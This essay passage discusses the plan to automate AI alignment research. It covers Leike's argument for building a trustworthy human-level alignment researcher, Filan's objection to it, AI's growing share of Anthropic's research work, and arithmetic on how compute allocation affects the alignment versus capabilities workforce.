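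Alignment experiments are quick and unusually informative. Researchers can record the activity of every artificial neuron in a model, change any of them and run the model again. Leike compares this to having a perfect brain scanner. Nelson's argument about cheap experiments therefore favours alignment over fusion, at least while today's models resemble the ones that matter.

AI also does a growing share of the work. By January 2026, Claude was writing almost all the research code for Anthropic's alignment team, running standard experiments with little help, and doing most of the transcript reading. In an informal poll around November 2025, the team's managers said they would give up 10 to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. If output is proportional to staff, the tools were making each person 11 to 33% more productive. That gain was modest, and models have improved considerably since.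 Leike's plan requires a far larger gain. If people still have to do 10% of the work, automation can speed up research at most tenfold, and a hundredfold speedup requires them to do no more than 1%.

Leike has also made the goal smaller, as Waymo did. He argues that people only need to build an AI that matches human alignment researchers and that they can trust to continue the work, rather than align superintelligence themselves, and that they could still read and check what this AI does. Filan objected in 2023 that a system that can solve alignment must be creative, good at planning and very knowledgeable about how AI can go wrong, so making it trustworthy may already require solving much of the problem. Leike replied that researchers could give it small, separate tasks that need no long-term goals, and that only experiments would show which abilities AI develops first.

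He also expects automation to help alignment more than capabilities research, because fewer people work on alignment. Suppose 100 people work on alignment and 1,000 on capabilities, and AI adds the equivalent of 10,000 workers to each. The alignment workforce becomes 101 times as large, and the capabilities workforce 11 times. But AI workers need chips, and companies decide which projects get them. If companies divide the chips in proportion to their current staff, both fields grow by the same factor and alignment loses this advantage. OpenAI's refusal to give the Superalignment team its promised share is a reason to doubt that alignment would get half the chips.
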